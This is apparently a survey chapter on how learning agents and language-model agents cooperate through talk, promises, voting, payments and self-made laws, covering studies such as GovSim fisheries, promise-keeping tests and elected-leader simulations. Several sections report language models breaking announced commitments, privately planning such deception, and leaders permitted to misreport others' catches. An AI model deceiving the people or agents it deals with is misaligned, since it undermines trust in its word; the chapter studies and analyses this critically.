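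The improvement came from the added motive, not the channel. Jaques and colleagues also trained agents that had the same message channel but learned what to send from the game reward alone. For most of training, these agents earned significantly less than agents rewarded for influence, and their symbols had almost no relation to what listeners did next. In Cleanup, the best results came from setting α to 0 for messages, so that the part of the network that chose them received no game reward. The channel was not necessary, since influence through movements scored somewhat higher than influence through messages in both games. In one Cleanup run, the agent rewarded for influence moved only when it was going for an apple, so others could infer from its movements whether apples had grown out of their sight.

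A small test without messages shows the motive more clearly. One agent was shut in a box, and another could either open the box or eat from an unlimited supply of apples outside. Agents with only the game reward never opened the box, while those with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, because freeing the other agent greatly changes what that agent does.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence need not be helpful, since an agent can change another's behaviour by getting in its way. They argue that influence through messages is safer because the listener learns its actions from the game reward alone and can ignore any message, so a sender can keep its influence only by being useful. Their data give this some support, since agents that were influenced more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The argument depends on agents meeting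 repeatedly, because in a single encounter a listener has no chance to learn that the sender lies.

### Talk around a shared lake

Language-model agents can make offers and promises from the start because they do not have to learn what messages mean. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test called GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), in which five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch. Everyone's catch then becomes public, and the agents talk freely. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. The agents can together take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, but if they take 60, the remaining 40 grow back only to 80. Fishing ends once the stock falls below 5 tons. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a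 pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models and counted the runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months. GPT-4o did best, at 53.3%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo at 40%. Most models never succeeded, and several ruined the resource in the first month.

Piatti and colleagues compared these runs with runs that had no discussion, and found that communication reduced overuse, the share of catches above the sustainable limit, by 21%. An automated analysis classed 62% of the conversation as negotiation. The agreements were not binding, since each agent chose its next catch in private, so the reduction was an effect of cheap talk. The setting was favourable to talk, because the agents met every month and could see whether the others had kept to an agreement, which makes the game more like a Stag Hunt than a single Prisoner's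 Dilemma. The agents also had to settle on a number, which is easier when they can talk.

Some of the failures had little to do with conflicting interests. Many models could not work out how their catch would affect the lake, and survival improved significantly when Piatti and colleagues prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. Interests did conflict when they added a newcomer that cared only about its own profit to a group of four GPT-4o agents, and the survival rate dropped from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one of the better runs, the newcomer started with a large catch, but the original four persuaded it to take less.

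Talk alone is still not enough with newer models. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and smaller versions of GPT-5.4, in a harsher fishery where an agent that cannot cover its needs starves. When agents could talk but not pass laws, 52.5% of runs lasted all 12 rounds without starvation, although a full lake could yield 50 units a round and the agents needed only 35. When the lake gradually shrank until there was no surplus, the figure was 5%.

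### Promises made and broken

GovSim measures catches but does not record whether agents kept their word. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six one-round games. Each model read the rules, what it had supposedly announced and what the others had announced, and then chose an action. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, with rates from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

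Many of these departures hurt nobody. When a model could gain by departing from its announcement without harming the group, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when its gain would come at the group's expense. Most models usually gave no sign in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. But the experimenters had assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same situations, and a model has little reason to treat a line in its instructions as its own commitment.

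A later experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let agents make their own announcements. Groups of five played ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, chose what to do, and then rated how much it trusted each of the others. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

One of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, works like a Prisoner's Dilemma. Five diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish gives 5 in enjoyment and costs 2, while an expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each nets 3, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each nets 2. A single diner who switches from cheap to expensive gains 3.8, because the others pay most of the extra cost. In groups of only GPT-5.2 agents, the agents broke 96.7% of their announcements and all ordered the expensive dish.

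Another game, Weakest Link, is closer to a Stag Hunt. Each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. If all choose 5, each gets 5, and an agent that drops to 4 gets only 4. An agent that makes no effort gets 0 whatever the others do, so it has nothing to gain by deceiving them, and Aumann's difficulty does not arise. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% of its announcements here, and Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in 1,000. GPT-5.2 and Llama each broke more than 50% of their announcements in the first round but only about 10% in the last. Of the two games, the models were more honest in this one, where in theory they have less reason to lie.

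Breaking an announcement can be cooperative. Groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma by announcing expensive and then ordering cheap, and earned 2.99 each. Honesty did not bring cooperation when Claude and GPT-5.2 played together. At first, both announced cheap and ordered expensive about nine times in ten. By the fourth round they announced expensive truthfully, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5. They ordered expensive throughout and never earned more than 2.

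Where agents broke their word most often, they had privately planned to do so for more than 90% of the announcements they broke. This figure could overstate how deliberate the deception was. The instructions told agents to maximise their own outcome and asked them separately what they would do and what they would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that a written plan is not a reliable record of how a model reached its choice.

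### Whether the words changed the actions

Language models have read a great deal of text in which people discuss shared resources in a cooperative tone, so their promises may be imitation, with no bearing on what they do. The Diner's Dilemma supports this for speakers. The opening announcements of Claude and GPT-5.2 suggested that the whole table would order cheap dishes, but the orders did not match.

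The objection is much weaker for listeners. A lone Llama agent among four Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma earned 0.02 a round while they earned 2.62, and among four GPT-5.2 agents it earned 0.82 while they earned 2.37. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced they would, but the others ordered the expensive one regardless. Llama did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing all the other announcements. Talk clearly changed what Llama did and lowered its earnings. The earnings gaps were much smaller in the other games, where following an announcement does not directly benefit agents who ignore it.

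The one-round experiments with assigned announcements support the same conclusion. In a game where a bar is worth visiting only if fewer than half the group go, the models nearly always changed their announced plan when they could gain by doing so. Because the gain depended on how many others went, this suggests that the models acted on the others' announcements while disregarding their own.

The GovSim result is harder to interpret. Removing the discussion changed the agents' catches, which suggests that their promises mattered. But a discussion also gives each agent more text about the lake and its limits, and the prompt about everyone doing the same shows that such reminders help even without promises. Changing one message while keeping everything else fixed, as Lowe and colleagues did to test for listening, would separate the effect of promises from that of reminders.

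The models may well act on messages because they were trained on text by people, who usually act on what others tell them. The effect would still be real, but it would depend on a habit that the game does not always reward. Cao and colleagues' selfish negotiators started without this habit and did not learn it. A Llama agent that learned from its losses in the Diner's Dilemma would have good reason to drop it.

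## Voting on a joint decision

In a binding vote, each agent submits a ballot and a voting rule turns the ballots into one decision. Unlike a promise, which an agent can break, the decision binds every agent, including those that voted against it. The simplest ballot is on the action itself, but groups can also vote on standing rules or elect a leader.

Something outside the vote has to carry out the result, such as a central controller for a fleet of robots. If each agent still controls its own actions, it can ignore the result, just as it can ignore a cheap-talk message.

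### Seven agents and three options

Even with enforcement, a vote can produce a result most voters dislike. Suppose seven agents have to choose one of three options.

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the plurality rule, each agent names one option and the option with the most votes wins. If everyone votes honestly, A wins with three votes to two each for B and C, although four of the seven agents rank A last. In head-to-head votes, B would beat A by 4 to 3 and C by 5 to 2. This makes B the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option head-to-head.

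The two agents that favour C can vote for B, which then wins by 4 to 3. This is strategic voting, which means casting a ballot that differs from one's true preference to get a better result. But the two agents that favour B could equally vote for C. If both pairs switch at once, B and C again get two votes each, and A wins. The four agents agree that A is the worst option, yet they have to coordinate their votes, and each pair would rather the other switched. Talking before the vote could help them agree on B or C.

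If only one of C's supporters switches to B, A and B tie at three votes. When ties go to A, no agent can get a better result by changing only its own ballot, so honest voting is an equilibrium in which the majority gets its last choice.

### What no voting rule can do

The obvious remedy is a better rule, but in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule has to give something up. He considered rules that turn the voters' rankings into a ranking for the group, and asked for four things:

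- The rule produces a consistent group ranking from any combination of individual rankings.
- If every voter ranks X above Y, so does the group.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how the voters order those two.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preferences the group ranking always follows.

With three or more options and a finite number of voters (at least two), no rule meets all four conditions. Plurality voting violates the third condition. If C's two supporters came to prefer B to C, B would overtake A, even though no voter had changed its ranking of A and B. With only two options, majority voting meets every condition.

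Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that strategic voting is hard to avoid. Their theorem covers rules that always pick a single winner without using chance, where at least three options can win and voters may rank the options in any order. Under every such rule, either one voter always gets its favourite or a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting its preferences. Software agents may make the problem worse, according to Nokia's *Designing fair elections for intelligent agents*, because they have the computing power to work out complex strategies.

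The theorem does not show how often misreporting benefits an agent, and relaxing any of its conditions may avoid its conclusion. For example, if one ballot is drawn at random and followed, honesty is optimal, because an agent's ballot affects the decision only when it is drawn, and it then determines the decision alone. However, the result is worse on average, since the seven agents would get A three times in seven and B only twice.

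### Voters that learn from repeated ballots

In iterative voting, agents can vote again after seeing the result, which may help them reach a better option. Much of the theory assumes that voters change their ballots one at a time, each making the best reply to the current votes. *Iterative voting and acyclic games* (2017) establishes that under plurality with a fixed order for breaking ties, this process always reaches an equilibrium, given a weak restriction on how voters may move. The process may not reach an equilibrium if ties are broken at random.

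Few other rules are sure to converge. *Convergence and Quality of Iterative Voting Under Non-Scoring Rules* (Koolyk et al., 2017) examined major rules that do not simply add up points for each option's place on the ballots, and found none that was sure to converge. Earlier work had found that among rules that do add up points, only plurality and veto, where each voter names an option to reject, were sure to converge. Convergence does not guarantee a good result either. When ties go to A, the seven agents are at an equilibrium from the first ballot, so best replies will never change their votes.

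*Learning Agents for Iterative Voting* (Airiau, Grandi and Perotto, 2017) replaced best replies with reinforcement learning. Each agent has its own preferences and its own reward, which depends on who won. All agents can change their votes at the same time, and they know only the winner of the last ballot. Each agent treats choosing a vote as a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It estimates the reward that follows each possible vote, mostly casts the vote with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries a less familiar one.

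Grandi (2022), in *Interaction and Expressivity in Collective Decision-Making*, gives results for nine voters and seven candidates, averaged over 7,331 sets of preferences that had a Condorcet winner. After about 300 ballots, the learners elected that candidate in roughly 85% of cases, which was better than the usual one-at-a-time dynamics and many established voting rules. This is probably partly because the learners try out different votes. If both of C's supporters happen to vote for B in the same round, they see a better result and have a reason to vote for B again. But a rule that compares every pair of options would need only one ballot to find the Condorcet winner if all voters submitted honest rankings.

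Voting on several questions at once creates another trap. Suppose three agents vote on three projects, and each wants exactly two of them to pass:

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

When agents vote on three projects, all three can pass even if that is every agent's last choice, for instance because the three together cost too much. *Multi-Agents Reinforcement Learning In Iterative Voting* (Liekah, 2023) uses this example and applies the same kind of bandit learner to such elections, with each possible set of answers as one arm. The agents again learned to make better collective decisions, though each was rewarded only for its own satisfaction.

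These learners could correct a bad result in the next round. But Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki (2026), in *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty*, trained self-interested agents for one-off elections with up to 40 voters and 20 candidates. The voters elect a committee, and each can approve any number of candidates. The three voting rules in the study are meant to represent minorities, so a voter has less influence on the remaining seats after a candidate it approved wins a seat.

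When agents knew everyone's preferences and could benefit from misreporting their own, they learned to do so, often by withholding approval from their favourite candidate. This helps if the favourite will win anyway, because the agent can use its influence on another seat. When agents knew only their own preferences, they instead approved their top few candidates. No agent could then gain more than 0.05 by voting differently, on a scale where its values for all the candidates sum to 1.

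These ballots were honest, but agents usually approved fewer candidates than would have been best for the group. Bürgermeister and colleagues then required each voter to approve a number of candidates equal to at least 40% of the committee's seats, rounded down. In 576 simulated elections, this requirement raised social welfare in about half the cases and lowered it in 3%. These results suggest that uncertainty can discourage some of the dishonest voting that, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, voting rules alone can't rule out, since an agent that can't predict the other ballots has little idea which lie would help.

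### Paying for influence

Payments give agents a reason to be honest even when they know everything about one another. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, discuss as a way to control harm between learning agents, asks each agent i to report a value v_i(a) for every option a. It selects the option a* with the highest total and charges agent i

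$$p_i = \max_b \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(b) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*)$$

The first sum is the most the others could have had if agent i's report were ignored, and the second is what they get when it is counted. An agent therefore pays exactly the loss its report causes the others, and pays nothing if its report does not change the result.

Suppose agent 1 values option X at 5, while agents 2 and 3 value option Y at 3 and 1. Every other value is 0. X wins by 5 to 4, and agent 1 pays 4, because the others would have gained 4 from Y. This leaves agent 1 with a net gain of 1. Agent 2 could make Y win by claiming a value of 5 instead of 3, but it would pay 4 for an outcome worth 3 to it.

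The same reasoning works for any set of values. After the payment, an agent receives its own value for the chosen option plus the others' reported values for it, minus an amount that it cannot affect. The agent therefore wants the option with the highest total of these values, and an honest report leads the mechanism to choose that option. In a single-item auction, this means that the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

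The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to the mechanism because the mechanism restricts the preferences agents can have. It assumes that, for every agent, a payment of 1 always cancels a benefit of 1. It also needs a trusted body to collect the payments. Agents must know what each option is worth to them, which a learning agent may not know early in training.

Honesty is optimal for each agent acting alone, but groups can still cheat. If agents 2 and 3 both claim to value Y at 6, Y wins by 12 to 5. Neither pays anything, because either report alone would have been enough for Y to win. Agents could arrange this by talking before they report, or by learning together for long enough.

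### Voting as a way to train one policy

In the elections described so far, the agents learn how to vote. *Voting-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent IoT* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2019) instead uses votes to train a single policy for a group of connected devices. All agents see the state s, and the system takes one action a for the group. Each agent m receives a private reward between 0 and 1. The goal is to maximize the sum of the agents' rewards, averaged over the long run without discounting.

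An agent's vote is a positive number μ for each combination of state and action. The system multiplies the agents' numbers together:

$$\mu^{\text{group}}_{s,a} \;\propto\; \prod_{m=1}^{M} \mu^{m}_{s,a}$$

In each state, the policy picks an action with a probability proportional to its group weight. During training, the system samples a state and an action, observes the next state s′, and lets each agent update its vote:

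$$\mu^{m}_{s,a} \leftarrow \mu^{m}_{s,a}\,\exp\left\{\beta\left[\frac{v_{s'}-v_s-C}{M}+r^{m}\right]\right\}$$

Here r^m is the agent's reward, β is the step size, C is a constant, and v is the agents' shared estimate of how good each state is for the future. The system then draws another sample according to the group weights and uses it to update v.

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product of the votes changes exactly as it would if a central learner had seen the sum of all the rewards. Suppose there is one state and two agents. Agent 1 gets 0.9 from action X and 0.1 from Y, while agent 2 gets 0.3 from X and 0.6 from Y. The totals are 1.2 for X and 0.7 for Y. With β = 1, the policy picks X 62% of the time after one update for each action, and 99% of the time after ten. No agent tells another its rewards, and each sends only one number per update, however large the problem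 is.

Xu and colleagues proved that this process approaches the best policy. Their measure of the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as

$$(4t_{\text{mix}}+M)\sqrt{\frac{|S|\,|A|}{T}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, T is the number of training steps, and t_mix measures how quickly the environment forgets where it started. Four times as many steps cut the bound in half. A central learner has the same guarantee. The proof requires a simulator that can be asked about any state and action, and an environment that forgets its starting point quickly under every policy.

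In simulations with 50 states and 10 actions, groups of 5 to 100 agents learned as fast as a central learner. In another test, 20 base stations on the ground voted on where a flying base station should hover to serve 200 moving phone users. Voting beat three other learning methods and came close to the best possible result. Xu and colleagues attribute part of its lead to the other methods' use of discounting. Each ground station did better than if a randomly chosen station had decided each time, but worse than if the system had served that station alone.

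The algorithm gives the agents no choice but to accept that loss. An agent that wants the highest total has no reason to misreport, since honest votes lead to it. But if agent 2 cared only about itself, it could vote as if X were worth 0 to it and Y were worth 1. Y would then have the higher total, 1.1 to 0.9, and agent 2 would get 0.6 instead of 0.3. The algorithm treats the agents as having the same interests even though their rewards differ. Xu and colleagues leave voting among competing agents to later work.

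### Two studies of city budgets

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which projects a city should fund. *Consensus-based Participatory Budgeting for Legitimacy* (Majumdar and Pournaras, 2023) tests whether 50 to 100 simulated residents can reach full agreement, using records from three Polish districts with 10 to 20 projects each. Each simulated resident is an agent that chooses a bundle of projects that fits the budget. It starts with the bundle closest to a real voter's ballot, then repeatedly exchanges its best bundle and that bundle's reward with randomly chosen agents until all agents settle on the same bundle.

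The agents reached full agreement, but this required slightly more compromise than any of the three voting rules. Majumdar and Pournaras measured how far the final bundle was from each voter's preferred one, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means nothing in common. The average distance was 0.68 under full agreement and 0.56 under the greedy rule, which funds the most popular projects that still fit the budget. Two rules designed to be fairer to minorities, the method of equal shares and Phragmén's method, scored 0.66 and 0.62 respectively.

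The agents' agreement is unsurprising because a project's reward was the same for all of them. It depended on the project's cost and on how often the district had proposed and funded similar projects in the past. A resident's ballot only decided where its agent started. The study is better understood as a way of pooling opinions than as a test of bargaining between residents who want different things.

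*Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (Adams, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2025) instead gives each agent its own interests. It models a 2023 election in Aarau, Switzerland, with 1,703 voters and 33 projects, and a 2019 election in Toulouse, France, with 1,494 voters and 30 projects. Each agent has its own neural network and distributes 10 tokens in Aarau, or 7 in Toulouse, among the projects. An agent earns a reward when a project it gave tokens to wins, provided the project serves causes the agent cares about, such as culture or the environment.

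Adams and colleagues compared the trained agents with the real voters under the greedy rule and under equal shares, which gives every voter an equal part of the budget to spend. The table shows the share of winning projects that a voter had supported, averaged over all voters, and the Gini coefficient of these shares, where 0 means that every voter had the same share.

| Election and rule | Winners supported, real voters | Winners supported, trained agents | Gini, real voters | Gini, trained agents |
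|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aarau, equal shares | 16.9% | 31.1% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Aarau, greedy | 27.8% | 36.7% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Toulouse, equal shares | 9.9% | 23.6% | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Toulouse, greedy | 14.6% | 25.0% | 0.34 | 0.12 |

With the real ballots, at least one voter in each case had supported none of the winning projects, but with the trained agents this happened only in Aarau under the greedy rule. In the other cases, the agents avoided it by moving tokens from expensive projects to cheaper ones. Adams and colleagues conclude that voters could find fairer compromises the same way.

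The numbers probably overstate how much better off the agents were. They include only the winning projects an agent voted for and leave out others it would have liked, so the score rises whenever an agent moves its tokens to a likely winner. The reward likewise gives an agent nothing for a project it likes unless it voted for it. The reward also partly explains the move towards cheaper projects, because it grows with the logarithm of the cost. A project costing 10,000 francs is therefore worth only a third more than an equally suitable one costing 1,000. Adams and colleagues also had to infer what voters cared about from their ballots, by assuming that voters favoured every cause their chosen projects served.

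### Pooling opinions

Ballots can also combine what agents know or think when none of them stands to gain by misreporting. A designer can then choose a rule purely for the quality of its decisions, or train a network to find one. In *Learning to Elect* (2021), Cem Anil and Xuchan Bao used neural networks that ignore the order of the ballots, so that every voter counts equally. The networks closely imitated established rules such as plurality. When trained to maximise social welfare instead, they found near-optimal rules that also worked for election sizes not seen in training. Learned rules offer no protection against strategic voters, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that picks a single winner from three or more options without using chance.

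Language models can pool opinions that people cannot express on a ballot. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) uses a procedure in which three to five people each write an opinion on a political question, such as whether to tax wealth. A language model drafts a statement that they might all accept, each person writes a critique, and the model revises the draft. Jarrett and colleagues trained other models to write the critique in a person's place, using records of 2,290 people in the United Kingdom.

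Jarrett and colleagues first compared the models' critiques with what the people had really written, and found that training and larger size both improved the match. They argue that a representative should also be judged by its effect on the outcome, meaning that the revised statement should be as acceptable to the person as it would have been with the real critique. When trained models replaced one person or the whole group, predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all, while untrained models lowered it significantly. But the predictions came from another model, not from the people concerned, and the representatives wrote only the critiques, after being given the person's real opinion. They were trained to imitate people, not to advance their interests, and the researchers intend them for simulations, not as substitutes for human decision-makers.

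Language-model agents that work on a problem together also need a way to choose a final answer. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), Lars Benedikt Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven decision methods while keeping the rest of the discussion the same. Voting did 13.2% better on reasoning tasks, while requiring consensus did 2.8% better on knowledge tasks. Adding agents improved the results, but adding rounds of discussion before a vote made them worse, possibly because the agents' answers became too similar for a vote to correct errors. All of these agents were trying to find the right answer, so the comparison doesn't show how voting and consensus would perform among agents that each want a different answer.

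## Voting on rules and leaders

A group that votes on actions has to vote every time it acts. If it votes on a rule instead, the result applies to every later case the rule covers. This saves votes, but the agents have to choose a rule before they know which situations will arise, and a bad rule stays in force until the group changes it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that communities had kept going for generations, and found that the people bound by the rules could usually take part in changing them.

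### A fine that selfish agents would vote for

In a public-goods game, each agent decides how much of its money to put into a common pot. Suppose five agents hold 10 units each. The game doubles the pot and splits it equally, so each unit returns 0.4 to the agent that gave it. Giving a unit therefore costs 0.6, so nobody contributes and each agent keeps its 10. If all five contributed everything, each would get 20.

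Now add a fine f for every unit withheld. If agent i contributes g_i, its reward is

$$10 - g_i + 0.4\sum_j g_j - f\,(10-g_i)$$

Contributing one more unit changes this reward by f − 0.6. With f = 0.7, every agent does best by contributing everything, and nobody pays the fine. Agents then vote between a reward of 20 with the fine and 10 without it, so even an agent that would never contribute voluntarily has a selfish reason to vote yes. With only two options, it also gains nothing from strategic voting. A contract could impose the same fine, but only on agents that accepted it, whereas a majority vote binds everyone.

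These results depend on someone collecting the fine. If inspectors notice only half of the withheld units, the expected fine is 0.35 per unit, and the agents still withhold everything. They end up with 6.5 each on average, less than without the rule. If the agents have to collect the fine themselves at their own expense, each would rather leave the work to the others, which is a second social dilemma.

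Rules can also go out of date. Suppose the pot starts to lose value, so that the agents share only 0.8 units for every unit they put in. A contributed unit then returns 0.16 to its giver, while a withheld unit is still worth 0.3 after the fine. Each agent therefore withholds everything, pays 7 units in fines and keeps 3. All of them would now vote to repeal the rule if they could.

### A tax vote in Minecraft

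Project Sid (2024), by the company Altera, was an early demonstration of language-model agents voting on a rule. In one experiment, 25 agents in the video game *Minecraft* had a written constitution that required them to pay a tax, putting a fifth of their belongings into a community chest at regular intervals. Three more agents campaigned for or against the tax. Partway through, the 25 gave their views, another agent turned these into amendments, and the group voted on them. The agents largely paid the required share. When the campaigners opposed the tax, the group voted to lower it and then paid less.

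The agents faced no fine for not paying, so the experiment does not show that a vote can make a selfish agent contribute. The models read the constitution as text, and models trained to follow instructions may pay a tax simply because they read an instruction to pay it. Altera also wrote the original law, designed the voting procedure and chose the campaigners' views. The experiment measured how much agents paid, but not whether the tax made them better off.

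### Elected leaders without powers

A group can also elect someone to propose its policy. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim, the simulated lake where agents fish in private and then talk. Four agents in each group stood as candidates, with instructions that gave them different attitudes to the group. Altruistic candidates put the group's catch before their own, and prosocial ones wanted both to be high. Individualistic candidates cared only about their own catch, and competitive ones wanted to do better than everyone else.

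In each cycle, the candidates wrote agendas and the other agents elected one candidate as leader by plurality. Every agent then chose its catch in private. Only the leader saw what each agent had taken. It reported to the group, truthfully or not, and opened the discussion. The remaining fish then multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons.

Faulkner and colleagues compared eight settings: three with different mixes of candidates, one with no leader, and four with a single permanent leader, one for each of the four types. They ran each setting ten times with instructions to be honest and ten times with permission to deceive. Groups of eight agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and groups of 20 ran on GPT-4.1, for 640 simulations of up to six cycles each.

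Faulkner and colleagues report that groups with elected leaders had 55.4% higher social welfare, measured as the total catch, and survived 128.6% longer than groups without a leader. The gains were uneven, as the table shows. It gives the average total catch, with the number of cycles survived in brackets.

| Model, group size and instructions | No leader | Elected leader | Permanent prosocial leader |
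|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8, honest | 118 (1.9) | 179 (4.5) | 221 (5.8) |
| GPT-4o, 8, may deceive | 118 (1.9) | 168 (4.1) | 197 (5.2) |
| GPT-4.1, 8, honest | 153 (3.5) | 178 (5.4) | 173 (6.0) |
| GPT-4.1, 8, may deceive | 127 (3.4) | 133 (3.3) | 166 (5.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, honest | 114 (5.9) | 213 (5.7) | 224 (6.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, may deceive | 129 (5.2) | 206 (5.8) | 211 (6.0) |
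| GPT-4.1, 20, honest | 100 (1.0) | 161 (5.6) | 173 (6.0) |
| GPT-4.1, 20, may deceive | 100 (1.0) | 134 (3.1) | 135 (4.0) |

If each row counts equally, elections raise catch by about 43% and survival by about 58%, well below the headline figures. In two rows, groups with elected leaders survived no longer than groups without leaders. The honest Gemini groups nearly always survived without a leader, but they were so cautious that they caught little more than half as much as groups with elected leaders.

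A permanent prosocial leader did better than elections on survival in every row and on catch in all but one. Elections are useful when nobody knows in advance who will lead well. Groups under a permanent competitive leader lasted between 1.0 and 1.5 cycles, and voters avoided that outcome by mostly choosing prosocial and altruistic candidates, often giving competitive ones no votes. However, good leaders need not be altruistic in every game. Faulkner and colleagues cite Oliver Slumbers and colleagues' earlier simulation of a space colony, in which less altruistic leaders were better at keeping the colony alive, possibly because they pressed the others harder to contribute to its upkeep.

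The comparison with leaderless groups is flawed because candidates fish too. In a group of eight they make up half the members, so an altruistic candidate that takes very little helps the lake even if it loses the election. This can't explain everything, though. A single prosocial leader among 20 honest agents was enough to raise survival from one cycle to all six, so the other agents must have been fishing differently.

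They did so voluntarily, since the leader's agenda was not binding. In the honest GPT-4o groups with one candidate of each type, competitive candidates took 11.5 tons per cycle, although an equal share of the sustainable catch was about 6. On a scale where 1 means equal catches, honest GPT-4o groups scored 0.79 with elected leaders and 0.97 with a permanent prosocial one. The vote gave the group a shared plan, which greatly helps with coordination, but an agent that wanted to take more still could. Faulkner and colleagues leave enforcement of the group's rules to later work.

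### Laws that run as code

Rehm made the vote binding. His agents live in the harsher fishery, where each of the five needs 7 units a round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. After fishing and talking, each agent may propose a law written as a short computer program. A law can cap catches, set penalties, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or expel an agent.

The system first runs each proposed law on a copy of the game. If the program fails or breaks the game's basic rules, for instance by creating resources from nothing, its author gets an error message and up to two chances to fix it. The agents then see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects, and vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round until the group amends or repeals it.

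Obedience is therefore mostly built in. By default, an agent that exceeds its cap loses the whole excess, and an expelled agent can't keep fishing. The experiment tests whether agents can choose good laws, but not whether they would obey a law they could break. Laws sometimes failed for other reasons. One group passed a law that topped up poor agents' accounts without taking the money from the treasury. The law passed the test because no agent was poor at the time, but the system cancelled every payment it later triggered.

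Rehm ran eight models five times each on three lakes, with and without the power to pass laws. The first lake had more fish than the agents needed. The second shrank until it could sustain 32.5 units a round, slightly less than the 35 they needed, and the third shrank until it could sustain only 28. On the third lake, fishing alone could not feed all five members of the group indefinitely.

| Lake | Runs without starvation, no laws | Runs without starvation, with laws |
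|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough over the whole game | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Even the improvement on the abundant lake is uncertain. Its p-value was 0.035 before Rehm corrected for running six such tests and 0.211 after. Laws helped five of the eight models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from zero successes to four in five runs, while Mistral Small 4 dropped from three to one.

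On the shrinking lakes, the groups needed to act early. Rehm measured this by when a group passed its first law or expelled its first member, not by how often it amended existing laws. On the poorest lake, including versions in which the agents could reason at length or started with a full treasury, 20 of the 66 groups that passed a law in the first round avoided starvation, as did four of the 24 that passed their first law in the next two rounds. All 30 groups that passed their first law later, or never passed one, starved. All seven groups that expelled someone in the first three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one in six of those that waited until the seventh round or later. Groups that acted early may simply have been more capable, so these figures don't prove that acting early saved them.

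### Who is named on the ballot

The agents proposed laws that would have reduced the demand for fish, but they voted them down. Across the three lakes, they voted on 2,171 valid proposals and passed 24.5% of them. Caps on catches passed 35.4% of the time. Laws that would immediately expel someone named on the ballot made up 16.9% of proposals and passed only 1.6% of the time. On the poorest lake, agents voted for such laws 6% of the time when they would be expelled and only 18% of the time when they would be spared.

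In the main experiment, only one of the 40 groups that could pass laws on the poorest lake avoided starvation. It had passed a law that expelled four of its five members, including the law's author. Three of those four voted for it. Rehm counts this as a success because his main measure covers only starvation, so "runs without starvation" can include runs that ended with a single agent at the lake.

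Voters approved expulsion far more often as a general rule for a future emergency than as an immediate measure against a named agent. Rehm took a law from one of the runs that suspends any agent unable to meet its needs when the stock falls below a threshold, and changed only the threshold. Approval was 8.3% when the law took effect at once, with the victim's name on the ballot, and 54.7% when it applied only if the stock fell further. Most voters understood what they were approving, since about two thirds of those shown the usual summary of the delayed law mentioned the expulsion in their reasons.

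This is close to a direct comparison between voting on an action and voting on a rule. When the law took effect at once, agents approved their own expulsion 3.0% of the time and another agent's 13.6% of the time. When it was delayed and named nobody, the figures were 55.0% and 54.4%. Adding the future victim's name to the delayed law cut approval to 13.9% for the voter's own expulsion but only to 51.3% for another agent's. Voters who don't know whom a rule will hurt have less reason to vote in their own interest. Here they could have used the list of catches on the ballot to work out who was at risk, but their votes suggest that few did.

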